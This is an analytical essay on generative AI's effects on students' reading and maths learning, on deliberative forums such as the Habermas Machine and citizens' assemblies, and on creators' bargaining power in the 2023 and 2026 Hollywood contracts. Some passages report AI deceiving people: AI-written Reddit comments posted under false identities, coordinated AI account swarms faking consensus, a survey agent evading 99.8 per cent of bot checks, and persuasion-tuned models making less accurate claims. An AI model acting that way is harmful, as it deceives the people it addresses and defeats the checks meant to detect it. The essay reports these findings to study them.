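Generative AI can't have started the decline in reading scores, which peaked around 2012, ten years before ChatGPT came out. Scores had fallen by about 14 of the 28 points by the 2022 test, and they fell by the other 14 in the next three years. AI could have contributed to this faster fall, but so could other causes. The OECD discusses absence from school, disruption in class, the pandemic, less help from families and a move away from reading for pleasure, and doesn't name AI among them. The share of students who spend more than an hour a day on social media rose by almost six percentage points between 2022 and 2025, according to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026).

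Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among students from well-off families and by only 4 among those from poor families. Well-off students also use AI for schoolwork more often, which is consistent with AI contributing to the decline. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and the OECD's comparison of AI users with non-users covers science scores, not reading scores.

By 2025, 46 per cent of students in OECD countries were using chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, and only 14 per cent said they never or almost never used AI for any of the schoolwork the survey asked about. Students who didn't use AI to summarise texts, draft assignments or do research scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did. But after adjusting for family background, the OECD's *Student school life and beyond* found that weekly users who said they used AI "to help me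 learn" did about as well as non-users. These comparisons don't show how AI affected scores, because students who are already struggling may be more likely to ask a chatbot to write their essays.

### Taking the AI away

Experiments that randomly assign who gets AI can separate its effects from existing differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (April 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online.

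In their first experiment, the researchers gave 354 people 15 fraction problems and let some of them use GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

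A larger repeat with 667 people added a short test beforehand. The researchers then used the same design with 201 people, who answered reading-comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table gives the results for the final problems, which everybody did without AI. It excludes people who failed basic checks.

| Task | People analysed | Correct: had AI before / never had it | Skipped: had AI before / never had it |
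|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.20 / 0.11 |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.10 / 0.07 |
| Reading | 168 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.01 |

The original fractions experiment probably overestimated the gap between people who had AI and people who didn't. To remove people who couldn't do fractions at all, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with GPT-5 could solve three by copying its answers. The rule excluded 26 per cent of those without AI and only 3 per cent of those with it, so more of the weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the repeat, the researchers screened people on problems that everyone had done unaided, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in how often people skipped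 problems was not, so the repeat on its own gives little support to the claim that AI makes people give up sooner.

Both differences in the reading experiment were statistically significant, but their size is uncertain because only 168 people took part. The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as skipping the passage, since nobody could have read it in that time. Skipping the passage is close to what PISA's hasty readers do.

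The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for answers. In the repeat, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get solutions, and they got 65 per cent of the final problems right. Those who had asked for hints or explanations got 76 per cent, about the same as the 77 per cent scored by people who had never had AI. Hints may be safe and answers harmful, but this comparison can't establish that, because the participants chose how to use the assistant. The few who had the assistant but ignored it scored 89 per cent, well above the group without AI, although neither group had any help. They must have been more able or more determined to begin with, in ways the short test beforehand didn't pick up. Those who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less determined from the start.

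People who had copied answers had practised less, and they may also have lost patience. They had not lost the skill itself, since nobody forgets how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. The researchers suggest that once an assistant has finished a task in seconds, doing it unaided feels slower and harder than it used to, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can manage. Either would discourage someone from opening a 300-page report. However, a parent worried about her children would have more to gain by persisting than the participants did.

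Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty ordinary mathematics classes in Turkish schools, over four 90-minute sessions. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, one group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a standard GPT-4 chatbot, and a third with the same chatbot given hidden instructions, written with teachers, to protect learning. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the standard chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than the textbook group, but scored 17 per cent worse on a test without the chatbot. Students with the guided version, which gave hints and withheld answers, solved 127 per cent more practice problems than the textbook group and did equally well on the test.

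The guided tutor avoided the harm, but students learned no more from it than from their textbooks. In both AI groups, a teacher relying on practice scores would have misjudged how much the students had learned.

### From minutes to years

The fractions experiments tested people immediately and only once, and the researchers acknowledge that a fifteen-minute session can't show whether the effect disappears by the next morning or grows with daily use. Over months, people might learn when an assistant is worth using, or they might stop practising altogether. The experiments also can't show much about never-skilling, because the adults in them had learned to read and do fractions years earlier.

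*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of records of ordinary schoolwork from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points around on a graph, which for most of that time a student could not. If students were just getting faster or lazier, both kinds should have changed. After ChatGPT came out, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 2.8 per cent each quarter relative to graph problems, which compounds to 27 per cent over eleven quarters. The total fall was 31 per cent for high-school students and 9 per cent for middle-school students, with no detectable change for ten- and eleven-year-olds.

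The researchers then looked at a placement test for new college students, which some take under supervision and some at home. After ChatGPT's release, students answered word problems faster at home but not under supervision, so outside help is the most likely explanation.

The researchers also examined a small set of questions that the software assigned at random. Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. Students who would once have got 60 per cent of the word problems right would now get about 53 per cent. At home, the same relative odds rose by 85 per cent. A change in the curriculum or in the kind of student could explain either the fall or the rise, but probably not both.

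This is the best large-scale evidence that students are learning less because of AI, but it has weaknesses. The drop under supervision is based on 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from 2 to 44 per cent. Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI. They also measured study time in a different group of students from those who took the placement test, so they can't show that the students who rushed their homework were the ones who later got the answers wrong. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

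A study in central China followed more than 26,000 pupils in grades 7 to 12 over 30 months. According to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*, those who used AI finished their homework faster and got better marks for it, but their exam scores dropped by up to 24 per cent. The full gap on entrance exams appeared only after about two years. Fortune (2026) reports that pupils who "outsourced" their homework, finishing it accurately in very little time, accounted for most of the decline. The pupils chose whether to use AI, so the scores of some who did might have fallen anyway. Still, if the effect does take two years to appear in full, a one-term experiment would miss much of it.

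The students in both studies were learning the material for the first time, so the results are closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. Both studies mostly concern schoolwork with correct answers. Of the studies here that took AI away or tracked its spread, only the 168-person experiment tested reading separately, and none tested whether people can judge a disputed claim on their own. It is reasonable to expect that someone who avoids the effort of a word problem will also avoid that of a long argument, but nobody has shown this yet.

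### Writing and calculators

Similar fears appear in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers writing to Thamus, a king of Egypt, as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves, and that they will seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text gets only the same words back.

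In Plato's Phaedrus, King Thamus complains that writing will weaken people's memory. He was partly right, since very few people now learn long epics by heart. But writing also let people compare two accounts, find contradictions between them, and criticise someone they had never met. Much of what counts as critical skill today grew out of writing.

Pocket calculators are a closer comparison. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in a 1986 review, which Gupta and Shabista cite. They found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally did not harm pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade (age nine or ten), when sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. The review supports two claims that critics of AI in schools also make, that the tool should supplement ordinary teaching and that it does the most harm to people still learning the basics.

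Some uses of AI are much like using a calculator. Someone who asks a chatbot for the meaning of an old word or the date of a treaty hands over one narrow step and does the rest of the thinking. Rismanchian and colleagues call this "cognitive offloading", a term they take from earlier psychologists, and contrast it with "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's output as their own answer with hardly any scrutiny. A pupil with a calculator still has to work out what to multiply and whether the result is plausible, while a pupil who pastes the whole problem into a chatbot does neither. Rismanchian and colleagues add that calculators and search engines brought no comparable loss of knowledge, but they can't test this with their own data.

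The calculator analogy is weaker for the skills people need in order to change course. People who can't do long division can still decide that their schools rely too much on calculators, but people who can't read a long report and weigh its evidence will find it much harder to decide whether their country relies too much on chatbots. A chatbot's answers, unlike a calculator's, also favor particular views of how a nation should remember a war, if only by what they leave out, and people who have lost the habit of checking are the least likely to notice.

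People may develop ways of judging claims with AI that nobody can describe yet, just as Thamus couldn't have imagined source criticism, so it would be a mistake to treat the present way of reading as the only one worth having. But new methods could replace the old only if they worked without the permission of the companies whose systems people wanted to change. Otherwise people would depend on those same systems to judge them, like the mother who can only ask the chatbot about its own summary.

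### Teaching that keeps the skill

Hints look safer than answers in both the Turkish classrooms and the American fractions experiments. The Star's *AI chatbots can improve student performance* (2026) reports on an OECD review that found lasting gains from AI tools made for education, whereas the gains from general chatbots disappeared or reversed when students had to work without them. But a pupil whose AI tutor at school withholds the answer usually has a phone with an assistant that gives it. The researchers who ran the fractions experiments therefore expect such tutors to help only a little unless AI companies design their general assistants with different goals.

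Supervision works, at least while it is in place. On the ALEKS placement test, it eliminated the difference in how long students took. But Rismanchian and colleagues note that supervising everyone would be expensive and would burden the poorest institutions most. They prefer tasks that are hard to hand to a chatbot, such as moving points on a graph, though they admit this protection weakens as AI systems learn to read images and operate a browser. It may be wiser to save supervision for the tasks where practice matters most. A school could have pupils read and argue about a hard text together in class, and worry less about how they look up facts at home.

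Schools can also teach pupils to check what AI tells them. About six in ten students in OECD countries said their teachers had set them a task of this kind. Among students who had this practice, those who used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher in science than those who used it less or not at all. However, according to a footnote in the OECD's chapter, practice in checking AI output was no longer associated with better scores on average after analysts accounted for the social background of students and schools, which weakens the case for lessons in AI literacy. Practice in checking online information of any kind was still associated with better scores. If that difference is real, schools might gain more by teaching pupils to check sources in general than by building a separate subject around chatbots. Poorer students were less likely to have had lessons in checking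 AI output, so any benefit currently goes mostly to better-off students, who need it least.

Students in schools that banned phones reported fewer distracted classmates, but countries that extended their bans between 2022 and 2025 did no better in reading over those years than countries that didn't.

The most direct way to teach students to read long texts is to assign them. In the 2018 round of PISA, students who read fiction and longer texts for school scored higher in reading than those who didn't, after the OECD accounted for their own and their schools' social background. Students who mostly read books on paper also tended to do better than those who mostly read them on screens. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's, because better readers may end up in classes that assign longer books. The data also predate chatbots that can summarise any assigned book in seconds, so a school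 that assigned long texts now would need students to do some of the reading in class.

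## Deliberative forums

A deliberative forum is a setting where people give each other reasons and can reach a shared judgement that has consequences. Juries, citizens' assemblies, union branches and school boards are examples, as is a group chat where neighbours organise a street festival. A mother who has read a 300-page report on a video app and concluded that the app harms teenagers can do little about it alone. She needs a forum where she can find out whether other people agree, hear what she has missed and settle with them on what to ask for.

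Suppose a town library has to decide whether to buy AI-written children's books. A poll could show that 58 per cent of residents are against it, but nobody who answers a poll has to hear why others disagree. Residents could post about the books online and would probably give plenty of reasons, but the discussion would end without a decision when they lost interest. Each resident could also discuss the question with a chatbot, which might be the best-informed conversation, but they would not learn what the other residents thought. At a public meeting, the librarians would have to give their reasons to parents who could answer back, and the library's board would then vote.

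To work, a forum needs real people as participants, a common set of facts, enough time for people to change their minds, and a way for their conclusion to lead to action. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had all of these when it considered the country's near-total ban on abortion. A polling company picked its 99 ordinary members to resemble the adult population, and they spent five weekends from November 2016 hearing the same doctors, lawyers and campaigners. They recommended changing the constitution, a parliamentary committee took up the proposal, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in May 2018. The process took 18 months, which is quick for constitutional change, though an app can change much faster.

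### Asking a machine instead of each other

People might stop using forums because a chatbot is easier. The best measurements come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was not yet much help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to these other sites. Experienced users posted less, as did beginners, so the site lost more than easy questions. By December 2025, Stack Overflow was receiving fewer than 4,000 new questions a month, according to its own data, down from around 200,000 at its peak in 2014.

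ChatGPT caused only part of that fall, because the site had been shrinking for years and many users found its moderators unfriendly. Answering a question about a programming error also isn't deliberation, since there is usually a right answer. But when people answered in public, others could correct them, and later readers could see the disagreement. A chatbot's answer is private, so nobody else can object to it.

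Nobody has comparable figures for parish councils or union meetings, and AI could affect those differently. A father who asks a chatbot how school budgets work may come to the meeting better prepared, or come for the first time, or he may decide he has his answer and stay at home. The Stack Overflow figures show that people will abandon a public discussion when a machine meets the need that took them there. But some people go to meetings to be heard by their neighbours, and a machine can't meet that need as easily.

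### Participants who may not exist

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. Some accounts used false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

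A draft of the study reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. This is weak evidence of persuasive power, because the draft never went through review and nobody knows how many of the "human" comments came from other people's bots. It is much clearer that the deception worked, since the invented people posted for four months in a forum whose active moderators and regular users cared about honest argument.

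A single operator could do this on a far larger scale. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, remember past conversations, coordinate with each other and adjust to how people respond. Such a swarm could make a fringe view look like the consensus. The article is mostly a forecast and doesn't measure how common these swarms are. But such accounts would be well suited to faking the kind of committed minority that overturned conventions in Centola and colleagues' experiments.

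Polls have the same problem. Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to fill in online surveys, and it passed 99.8 per cent of the checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents.

Fake participants would do damage even if they persuaded nobody. Once people know that some accounts are fake, they can dismiss real objections as the work of bots. A company accused of harming teenagers, for example, can dismiss complaints from real parents this way. Identity checks would help, but they would also drive out people who need anonymity, such as someone describing abuse or criticising an employer. Meeting in person avoids the problem almost entirely because bots can't attend. Someone may still read out arguments that a chatbot wrote, but the others can question that person.

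### Persuasion that outpaces checking

People need time to test an argument, and they may not get it when talking to a persuasive machine. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models, and checked the accuracy of about 467,000 claims the models made. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect on opinions by as much as 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by as much as 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a much smaller effect. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

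A person chatting alone can't check dozens of claims in a few minutes. If a speaker at the library meeting rattled off thirty statistics, there's a fair chance a teacher or librarian in the room would know that one was wrong. But the experiment may overstate the effect outside a study, because its participants were paid to take part and most people don't seek out political arguments with software. In a real campaign, machines used by opposing sides might also partly cancel each other out.

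The same method can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory each of them believed and used evidence to argue against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still down two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

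So people can gain from being persuaded by a machine, provided its makers want it to be accurate. But even then, if everyone prepares for the library meeting with the same chatbot, they will probably overlook the same things, and may take their quick agreement as a sign that they are right.

### A machine that drafts common ground

Some researchers want to use AI to improve deliberative forums. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that norms are legitimate if everyone affected could accept them after a free exchange of reasons.

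The system works with small groups, usually of five people. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether the voting age should be 16. A language model then drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election. The group picks one of the leading drafts, and each member writes a criticism of it. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the members choose again.

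Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Members' views moved closer together, with agreement rising by about eight percentage points. The successful statements followed the majority but included dissenters' points. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

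The human mediators were other participants, and the researchers offered them a bonus for writing good statements. A professional facilitator might have done better, though few local meetings can afford one. The machine also doesn't check facts, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, so a group that shares a false belief can converge on a statement containing it. And because the system selects drafts by predicted approval, it may favour wording that nobody objects to. For example, "The library should weigh cost and quality carefully" could win easily but give the librarians no guidance on what to buy.

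The members never speak to each other, either. They give their reasons to the machine and get back a text, so nobody has to answer another member's objection or explain a change of mind. AI can help without replacing that exchange. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired people who disagreed about gun control in an online chat and offered some of them AI suggestions for rewording a message before they sent it. Their partners reported better conversations, and the suggestions didn't shift anyone's views on guns. That seems closer to what a forum needs, because people still had to respond to each other.

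AI mediation may also discourage people from taking part. In a survey experiment, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*) found that Germans were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI than one run by people, and expected it to be worse. Those who distrust AI most would presumably be the first to stay away, so a forum on AI's place in culture would lose many of the people most likely to object.

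A forum that uses AI to draft its group statements can still be an independent check on AI, depending on the subject and who runs the system. A group discussing the voting age takes little risk, because its members can reject any statement that misrepresents them, though they are less likely to notice what the AI left out. If the group used Google's AI to discuss what Google's search page should show, it would be relying on the company to draft a complaint against itself. Voting is not enough protection, because members can only vote on the options they are given. They could reduce the risk by publishing everyone's original opinions alongside the final statement, letting members submit their own drafts, and using a system whose owner has no stake in the result.

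### Assemblies with power over cultural AI

Even a good forum changes nothing if institutions ignore it. In *Memetic Capture*, Subramanyam Sahoo proposes permanent citizens' assemblies whose decisions regulators would have to follow. Members would be drawn by lottery, with places reserved for different cultural communities, ages, regions and economic positions. Indigenous peoples, linguistic minorities and other marginalised groups would get guaranteed seats in proportion to their "cultural stake" rather than their share of the electorate. Independent advisers would explain the technology, and mediators would help members from different cultures understand each other.

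The assemblies would issue mandates, which regulators would turn into rules for AI companies. Officials couldn't set a mandate aside at their discretion, though courts could review it for breaches of fundamental rights. Mandates covering several communities would need a supermajority, and communities whose values conflicted with a general mandate could opt out. Each assembly would take up each domain, such as AI companions, on an 18-month cycle. An assembly on companions might require them to disclose that they are artificial, forbid designs that exploit loneliness, or require companions to refer users who show signs of long dependence to a human.

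Sahoo accepts that an 18-month cycle can't keep up with AI. Even blog posts can struggle to keep up. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research*, the mathematician Baker (2026) explains that huge new results kept delaying his plans to write a considered post about AI, so he finally wrote a hurried one before bed. Sahoo would require companies to get the assembly's approval before releasing a new class of cultural AI, and to show that it was safe for the culture. He offers a short proof that a new class can do no harm while its approval is pending. This holds only because nobody is allowed to use it during that time, and it gives little evidence about what happens afterwards.

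Approval in advance would stop a new kind of product more easily than a gradual change to an old one. A company with permission to run an AI companion could retrain it every month, and somebody would have to decide when it had become a new kind of product. People can also run some AI models on their own computers without telling anyone. An assembly may learn little from a product that nobody has used, so it might do better to allow a small trial with a fixed end date. It could then hear from people who had used the product, which would be withdrawn unless members voted to keep it.

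Giving any public body this power is also dangerous. From 1737 to 1968, British theatres could not stage a new play for the public until the Lord Chamberlain's office had approved it. Sahoo's assemblies would approve systems, not individual works, but their mandates could strongly affect what those systems tell people. He suggests an assembly might ask whether an AI companion fits the community's preferred structure of human relationships. In a community where most people expect daughters to obey their fathers, a companion that told a girl she could refuse a marriage might fail that test.

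Sahoo recognises some of this, warning that asking for "the values of community X" can freeze an identity that its members are still arguing about, and that organised groups could capture an assembly. He relies on rotating membership, open proceedings and regular renewal to limit the damage. A lottery makes an assembly hard to pack, but a government could still choose the advisers, write the questions or decide which groups count as communities. Courts would not protect the girl in countries where they lack independence, which is where she most needs protection.

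A community might deliberate properly and choose more AI in its culture, even if this left its members with less influence later. Sahoo says this further difficulty has no clean solution, but he would respect the choice while keeping the means to reverse it. That suggests a narrower job for the assemblies than the one he gives them. They could insist that people know when they are talking to a machine, can leave it without losing their friends or records, and can get the information needed to judge its effects. Rules like these protect the ability to change course, and an assembly can make them without deciding what a good family or a good song is.

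### Mathematicians argue about AI

Mathematicians spent much of 2026 arguing in public about AI's place in their culture. The idea for a joint statement came up in a pub during a conference in Cambridge, according to *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration* in the university magazine Cursor. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others discussed the subject at a conference in Leiden in September 2025. Sixteen of them spent the next eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) and gathering comments from colleagues. Rodrigo Ochigame, one of the drafters, told Gizmodo that consensus was hard to reach and that the process "tested everyone's patience" (*A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*).

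They published the declaration on 2 June, with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. On authorship, it recommends that credit and responsibility belong to people and never to an automated system, that authors disclose the tools they used, and that they make a real effort to find the earlier work that an AI result draws on. The drafters also want results to go through peer review, because companies that announce results in press releases get publicity before anyone can evaluate the work.

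Three months later, on 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after 88 hours of work by thousands of AI agents (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, 2026). On 11 September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that companies racing to solve them as a benchmark are damaging the field. In their view, famous problems had been useful because mathematicians who worked on them developed new ideas and trained students, and mass-produced answers could end this. The signatories wrote the text after about a week of discussion among themselves, and Tao regretted that they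 had no time to consult others as the Leiden group had.

By 16 September the letter had more than 7,200 signatures. Signing a text is closer to answering a poll than to deliberating, and the deliberation took place in the replies. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but objected to the suggestion that understanding is the right goal and solving problems merely a tool. He argued that some mathematicians want understanding so that they can solve problems, and that the field has benefited from having both kinds of mathematician. He also worried that the community might divide bitterly. Tao published the dissent on his own blog.

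Proofs and Prompts, a site where mathematicians discuss AI, published two more critiques in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that standards of understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have never fully understood. M. Levent Doğan agreed that understanding is valuable but pointed out that, long before AI, universities had rewarded people for the number of papers they produced. He thought the medallists had wasted a chance to change those rewards, which mathematicians control themselves.

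### What the mathematicians had

This was a good argument by the standards of public debate. People signed their names, and many of them knew each other. Gowers disclosed that OpenAI had given him free access to its models but had never paid him, so readers could judge whether that mattered, as they could not with a stranger on Reddit.

Mathematicians also share a test for truth that most cultures lack, because they can check each other's proofs. They can also test AI for themselves. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao describes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but never posted online, so that no model can have learned the answers. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026), Green argues that this kind of first-hand knowledge lets mathematicians see how fast AI is advancing without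 relying on companies' publicity. Parents can't run a similar test to find out whether a feed has made their children crueller.

Even so, the mathematicians shared more facts about the proofs than about the companies' behaviour. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of copying the unusual approach that he and a researcher at Anthropic had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having any access to their work, and a proof checker cannot settle that dispute.

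The mathematicians' group had the weakest route to action. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, and they chose to set up an independent one instead. Its nine members are unpaid, and Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says they have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public beyond ordinary confidentiality. But AGMAI states on its page, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that it has no decision-making power at any company. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, reports that it also doesn't advise OpenAI on the pace of its internal research.

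After receiving more than 600 replies from mathematicians, the group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. The paper first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, then advised them on how to release results if they continued. A week later, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released results from such a model and said it had drawn on the group's advice about releasing them. The release contained 722 manuscripts, according to the Indian Express article *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, objected that OpenAI had ignored the group's main request.

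The mathematicians had therefore reached a judgement, but they needed OpenAI's consent to carry out its most important part. Even that consent may not be enough. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that anyone with access to the models can now use them on famous problems, so the work will continue whether or not anyone approves.

Mathematicians have full control over their own institutions. Their journals can set rules on authorship, and their departments can decide what earns someone a job, without asking any company. The general public has fewer such institutions, no list of members and little agreement on what would count as evidence. But unlike the mathematicians, it has a parliament that can compel a company to act.

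Mathematicians can also decline to cooperate. The medallists pointed out that ideas from AI become a living part of mathematics only if willing mathematicians develop them and connect them to the rest of the field. More than a month after OpenAI's release, Karagila (2026) wrote in *Blog posts from 2026* that most of the mathematicians he had talked to were in no particular rush to read the papers, and that some were debating whether to read them at all.

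## Economic leverage of human creators

Leverage is the power to influence others by withholding something they need. Mathematicians who leave OpenAI's papers unread, for example, are withholding the field's acceptance of its results, which the company wants. Creators with leverage can refuse to go on as before, which gives the companies that need their work a reason to negotiate.

People can have income, fame or legal rights without having leverage. A composer may live on a state stipend, but if nobody needs her music, nobody has to respond when she stops writing it. An actor may be famous, but if a studio owns a lifelike replica of him and can use it freely, the studio loses little when he refuses to work. A photographer may own the copyright in her pictures but be unable to afford a lawsuit to enforce it. Few viewers could name a soap opera's writers, but the show would go off the air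 if they all stopped working and nobody could replace them.

### A bargain between a studio and its writers

Suppose a series earns a studio 100 with human writers and 40 with an AI substitute. The two sides gain 60 by reaching a deal. If they split that evenly, the writers get 30 and the studio keeps 70, which is the 40 it could have earned anyway plus its half of the gain. If the AI improves until the substitute earns 90, there is only 10 to share and the writers get 5, although they write as well as before and the series is just as popular. In general,

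writers' pay = (H − A) / 2

where H is what the series earns with human writers and A is what it earns with AI.

With the better substitute, a basic income of 20 would give the writers 25 to live on instead of 5. The studio would still pay them only 5, because they would get the other 20 whether or not they worked. In practice, the extra income might help them hold out through a strike and win more than half of the gain, but the whole gain would still be only 10.

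Collective action makes a large difference when the AI substitute is poor. Suppose a series has ten writers and would still earn 99 if any one of them left. A writer who bargains alone can withhold only 1 and gets 0.5, so ten separate deals come to 5. If all ten refuse together, they can withhold 60 and get 30, or 3 each. But against the better substitute, the whole group gets only 5, the same total that ten writers bargaining separately got when the AI was poor. A union can also make the substitute less attractive. If its contract required the studio to pay 30 into a fund whenever it replaced writers with AI, the substitute would be worth 60 instead of 90, and the writers would get 20.

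Copyright can lower the value of the substitute too. If the law doesn't protect a series that no human wrote, rivals can copy it, and it might earn 70 instead of 90. The writers would then get 15. How much human input a work needs for protection is still in dispute in the United States. *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) describes an artist's lawsuit against the Copyright Office over an image he made with AI. Copyright also helps writers if the AI needs works whose owners can refuse to license them. But Hollywood studios usually own the scripts they commission, so the studios often hold the right to refuse.

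Audience preference has the same effect, provided that viewers can tell which series are written by AI. If enough viewers avoid those series to cut the substitute's earnings by 20, the writers gain 10.

AI can also increase writers' leverage if it improves their work more than it improves the substitute. If AI tools raised the series' earnings with human writers to 130 while its earnings with the substitute stayed at 90, the writers would get 20.

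### Using leverage to change how works get made

Creators who can refuse work can bargain over more than pay. They can demand credit, insist that a company tell audiences when it has used AI, or decline to write another imitation of last year's hit. A company can reject the same demands from creators it can replace without losing anything.

In June 2015, Taylor Swift announced that she would keep her album *1989* off Apple's new streaming service because Apple didn't plan to pay musicians during customers' free trials. Independent record labels had already complained about the same terms. Within a day of Swift's announcement, Apple agreed to pay during the trials, which also benefited other musicians.

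Creators won't necessarily use their leverage to push a culture in the direction the public wants. They have their own interests, and a union may reasonably prioritize better health insurance over better television.

### What the Hollywood strikes secured

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023 and reached a tentative deal on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days the same year.

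Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the terms writers won in their contract. AI does not count as a writer. If a company gives a writer an unpublished AI script to improve, it must treat the writer as the script's first writer, so it can't pay the lower fee for a rewrite. The company must also say when material came from AI, and it can't make writers use AI. The fee rule removes one of the savings that made AI scripts attractive. The other rules set norms about credit and honesty that pay alone would not have settled.

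These rules apply to projects for which a producer hires a Guild writer, as Akin Gump explains. A studio that no longer needed writers would have little reason to care about the rules, and this gap will matter more as AI improves.

The actors secured informed consent and payment for digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a particular performer. According to SAG-AFTRA, a producer also needs an actor's consent to prompt an AI system with the actor's name and features to create an artificial performer with, say, the actor's recognisable nose.

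### The 2026 contracts

Neither union went on strike when these contracts ran out in 2026. The writers approved a four-year deal in April, with 90.4 per cent of 4,738 votes in favour, as TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026) reports. The deal keeps the 2023 rules on AI. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, a company must now also tell the Guild if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the Guild can ask to discuss the licence and any payment. The studios did not commit to paying writers for such licences, as Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026) reports.

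The Writers Guild concentrated on its struggling health fund, which will receive at least $321 million in additional contributions. John August, co-chair of its negotiating committee, said members' first reaction was relief at avoiding a strike while the industry was contracting (Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios* (2026)). People find it harder to strike when they are short of work, whatever caused the shortage.

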